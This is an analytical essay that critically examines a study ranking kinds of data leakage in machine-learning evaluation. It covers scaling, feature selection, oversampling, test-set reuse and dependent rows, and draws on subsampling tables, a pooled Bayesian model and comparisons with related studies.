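Selection leakage tops Roth's ranking because of the +0.040 AUC for choosing among ten configurations. That figure has the weakest baseline, because it includes some of the real benefit of comparing models. Fregonara and colleagues used a design that removed this benefit and often found a small gap.

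Roth's figures for the best of ten seeds, target encoding and copied rows don't have this problem, because the two arms of each comparison differ only in the leak. All are well above the 0.003 that a change of seed can produce, so scaling is clearly the smallest leak in the group. The order of the rest is much less certain, because they are all near 0.02 and a fair figure for choosing among configurations may be too.

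The answer also depends on which steps count as preprocessing. Target encoding and label-based feature selection are preprocessing steps, and on small or wide datasets they inflate scores more than choosing a model does. The claim that preprocessing leakage matters least holds only for steps that ignore the labels.

### Independent rows, classical models and clean tables

Roth assumes independent rows in the core experiments, which use six classical algorithms and no neural networks and run mostly on tidy academic tables. Roth also introduced the leaks deliberately, and points out that natural ones, such as those inside automated tuning tools, may behave differently.

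Outside such tables, dependence between rows can matter more than anything else. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, tested two leaks on three public collections of electrical brain recordings from 28 to 84 people each. Putting segments of the same person's recording in both the training and test sets raised the accuracy of an ensemble of decision trees by 25 points on average, and that of a recent model pretrained on thousands of hours of recordings by about 23 points.

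Selecting features on all the people raised accuracy by 8.7 points when each person contributed a single row, but made a negligible difference when each person contributed many segments and the researchers kept half of the features. Racz and Csukly reviewed 119 published evaluations and found at least one of these leaks in 74. The median accuracy was 97% for the leaky evaluations and 86% for the clean ones.

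Nested cross-validation, the remedy for selection leakage, does not prevent leakage between dependent rows. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that it cannot repair an outer split that puts members of the same group in both the training and test data. In a real-data example in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), nested cross-validation still gave an overly optimistic error estimate, apparently because related rows were in different folds.

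Copying also has large effects in text and network data. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* (2026) cut long social media posts into chunks and balanced the classes. Doing this before the split raised the macro-F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over classes) from 0.670 to 0.960 for boosted trees, but only from 0.658 to 0.686 for logistic regression. The boosted trees' advantage therefore grew from 0.012 to 0.274. In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks* (2026), resampling before the split added 7.4 to 9.1 points of accuracy for three tree-based models.

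Roth accepts much of this objection, limits the ranking to tables with independent rows, and says that leaks through time or group may matter most in other data. The objection weakens the claim that selection leakage matters most, but it gives little reason to worry about scaling, whose effect has been near zero in medical imaging too. Label-free steps with far more capacity to memorize individual rows, such as autoencoders, remain untested.

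### What happens as rows are added

Roth repeated four of the leaks on random subsamples of the same datasets. The table gives the average inflation in AUC points.

| Rows | Oversampling before the split | Best of ten seeds | Choosing a configuration by test score | Standardising on all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 17.7 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
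| 500 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | Set aside | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | Set aside | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The lower two rows use a different, smaller set of datasets. Roth's separate noise estimate gives slightly higher figures for configurations and seeds at most sizes up to 1,000 rows, and Roth doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

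At 50 rows, scaling before the split is clearly the smallest leak, and the smallest of the other three is 23 times as large. At 10,000 rows, only choosing a configuration still raises the score much, and Roth estimates that this gain is mostly the real benefit of comparing algorithms. Scaling a 50-row table before the split inflates the score about as much as picking the best of ten seeds on a 10,000-row table.

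Roth nevertheless writes that, within any single experiment, dataset size "explains almost nothing". That statement comes from a statistical model that fits one slope for row count across all its experiments, −0.002 AUC for each standard deviation of the logarithm of the row count. A shared slope averages leaks that shrink quickly as datasets grow with leaks that never had an effect, so it can't show that size is irrelevant to each one.

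Roth's raw correlations between inflation and the logarithm of the row count are −0.37 for oversampling and −0.27 for seeds. Roth attributes them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears within each group. But Roth calculated them separately for each experiment, so pooling can't have produced them.

The subsampling experiment is better evidence about size because it changes only the number of rows, whereas comparing different datasets also changes the difficulty of the task, the noise and the features. Adding rows to a given dataset usually shrinks the leak, but row count is a weak guide to which of two datasets will have the larger one. Roth infers from the model that there is no "safe zone" in which analysts can relax, but the table suggests there is one for scaling when the rows are independent and number about 500 or more.

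### Four leaks at once

Real projects can contain several mistakes at once. Roth built a workflow that scaled using all rows, selected features using all the labels, copied 10% of the test rows into training, and tuned on the test set. The combined inflation was smaller than the sum of the separate inflations on 91.8% of datasets, and the median ratio of the combined inflation to that sum was 0.03.

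Some shortfall is inevitable, because every leak closes part of the same gap between the clean AUC and 1. Roth's explanation is that selection sets a ceiling and the weaker leaks add little once selection is present. If so, the combined effect would roughly equal the largest single effect, which is at least a quarter of the sum of the four, and the ratio would be 0.25 or more. A ratio of 0.03 means that, on a typical dataset, the four leaks together inflated the score less than the worst one did alone.

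The leaky feature selection may have thrown out useful columns, lowering the score that the other leaks were raising. The clean arm may also have used properly tuned settings instead of one picked at random. Until someone publishes the scores of both arms, the experiment is poor evidence that combined leaks are mild.

### Pooling the experiments

Roth also fitted one Bayesian model to 12,103 measurements from seven experiments. The model estimates an average inflation for each class of leak, lets each experiment and each dataset deviate from that average, and includes slopes for the number of rows, the number of features and class imbalance.

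| Class of leak | Experiments | Estimated inflation (AUC) | 94% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free preprocessing | 1 | −0.002 | −0.018 to 0.013 |
| Selection | 4 | 0.006 | −0.010 to 0.022 |
| Copying and oversampling | 2 | 0.025 | −0.004 to 0.053 |

All three intervals include zero, and the estimate for copying is larger than the one for selection. Roth attributes this to the variety of experiments within each class and to the model pulling estimates towards the overall average, and says that the individual experiments remain significant. The variety does widen the intervals, but the pull towards the average can't explain the selection estimate of 0.006. The four selection experiments average 0.027, and all seven experiments would average 0.015 even if both copying experiments had shown no effect. The model may give more weight to datasets with precise scores, where selection leaks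 are smaller.

Roth reports that inflation varies 2.6 times as much between experiments as between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.005, but warns that the experiments also differ in their algorithms. The leftover variation, which reflects how a particular dataset responds to a particular leak, is larger than both, with a standard deviation of 0.025. It accounts for about three quarters of the variance, while the experiment accounts for a fifth and the dataset for 3%. Knowing the kind of leak therefore helps predict inflation more than knowing the dataset does, but Roth's statement that mechanism predicts the size "almost entirely" is far too strong.

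### Agreement between the three studies

Roth, Sharma, and Rosenblatt and colleagues agree that copied rows inflate scores and that label-free preprocessing doesn't noticeably inflate them, although regressing out covariates on all participants lowered r by up to 0.09. Rosenblatt and colleagues found a similar order of effects with two other models and with scans of the brain's physical wiring.

The studies disagree about how much selecting features with the labels inflates scores. Rosenblatt and colleagues found it to be one of the two worst leaks, and Sharma found it to be the second worst of five, but Roth found it negligible on ordinary tables. The number of features per row explains most of the difference, since Rosenblatt and colleagues had thousands of brain connections and Sharma added at least 150 noise columns. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*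 (2026) reports a result between these extremes, in which selecting features on the full dataset raised the score of one protein panel from 0.737 to 0.773.

Roth says the right check is to repeat the experiments on another collection of datasets. Nobody appears to have done this or published a detailed criticism of the experiments. Roth's confirmation half closely reproduced the discovery half, with a d_z of 0.92 against 0.94 for choosing among configurations. Both halves share the same code and baselines, so their agreement rules out a sampling fluke but not a design flaw.

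Sharma's study, from later in 2026, comes closest to a partial replication, though it doesn't mention Roth. It supports ranking scaling and imputation low, but it didn't test choosing by held-out score, so that route's top ranking has no independent check on ordinary tables. Roth also has an interest in the outcome, because *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), a companion paper, uses the measured sizes to judge the rules in Roth's software. Those rules also block scaling before the split, and Roth says the ranking was not chosen to fit them.

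### Size, frequency and the cost of prevention

Roth recommends fixing selection leakage first because it is the most prevalent, but Roth uses "prevalence" to mean the share of datasets on which the leak raises the score, not how often analysts make the mistake. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a program that looked for leaks in 107,603 public data-science notebooks on GitHub.

| Problem | Flagged by the program | Found by hand in 100 notebooks |
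|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | 12.3% | 20 |
| Test data used repeatedly, with no independent test set | 18.5% | 32 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 6.5% | 8 |

Almost all the program's warnings in the hand-checked sample were correct, but it missed about a third of the leaks. Reusing test data was the most common problem by either count. If each of the 32 notebooks that reused test data had picked the best of ten seeds, inflating its AUC by 0.016, the average inflation over all 100 notebooks would be about 0.005. The 20 with preprocessing leakage would add almost nothing to that average if the step was scaling. Inflation from overlap is harder to estimate, because some notebooks tested a model on the same rows it had trained on.

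Of the 41 reviews of published science in Princeton University's running list, 10 report preprocessing on training and test rows together, 14 report a missing test set, and 11 report dependent rows. The preprocessing entries include oversampling, so they mix the mildest leak with one of the worst. A rare leak can also do great damage. Rosenblatt and colleagues think leaky feature selection is probably uncommon in brain imaging, but they describe a prominent paper that used it to predict suicidal thoughts in young people. The model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the leak. The paper had 254 citations, and the journal has since retracted it.

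The remedies also differ in how much work they take. Nested cross-validation needs several times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, and *RobustModelMaker* cites evidence that its estimates also vary more. Splitting by person needs identifiers that most public datasets no longer have. For scaling, a software pipeline refits the step in each fold with almost no extra work, which is why Roth still advises doing it.

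Putting every fitted step into a pipeline prevents the scaling leak and also keeps test labels out of feature selectors and target encoders. An oversampling step can go in the pipeline too, if it runs only during fitting. Sharma recommends the general rule of splitting first, then fitting everything that depends on data using only the training portion. Using a scaler to teach this rule makes sense, even though the scaling leak is nearly harmless.

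The habit is still far from automatic. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that AI agents writing machine-learning code often join the training and test data before scaling or imputing. This is common in code for Kaggle competitions, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set, but it would be wrong in a study that claims to predict new cases.

Preventing leakage by imputing inside every fold can be slow, however, and Jaeger and colleagues found that it barely changed the performance estimate when new rows came from the same population. With a large table, an analyst could reasonably impute once while comparing models, then impute inside the folds for the reported score.
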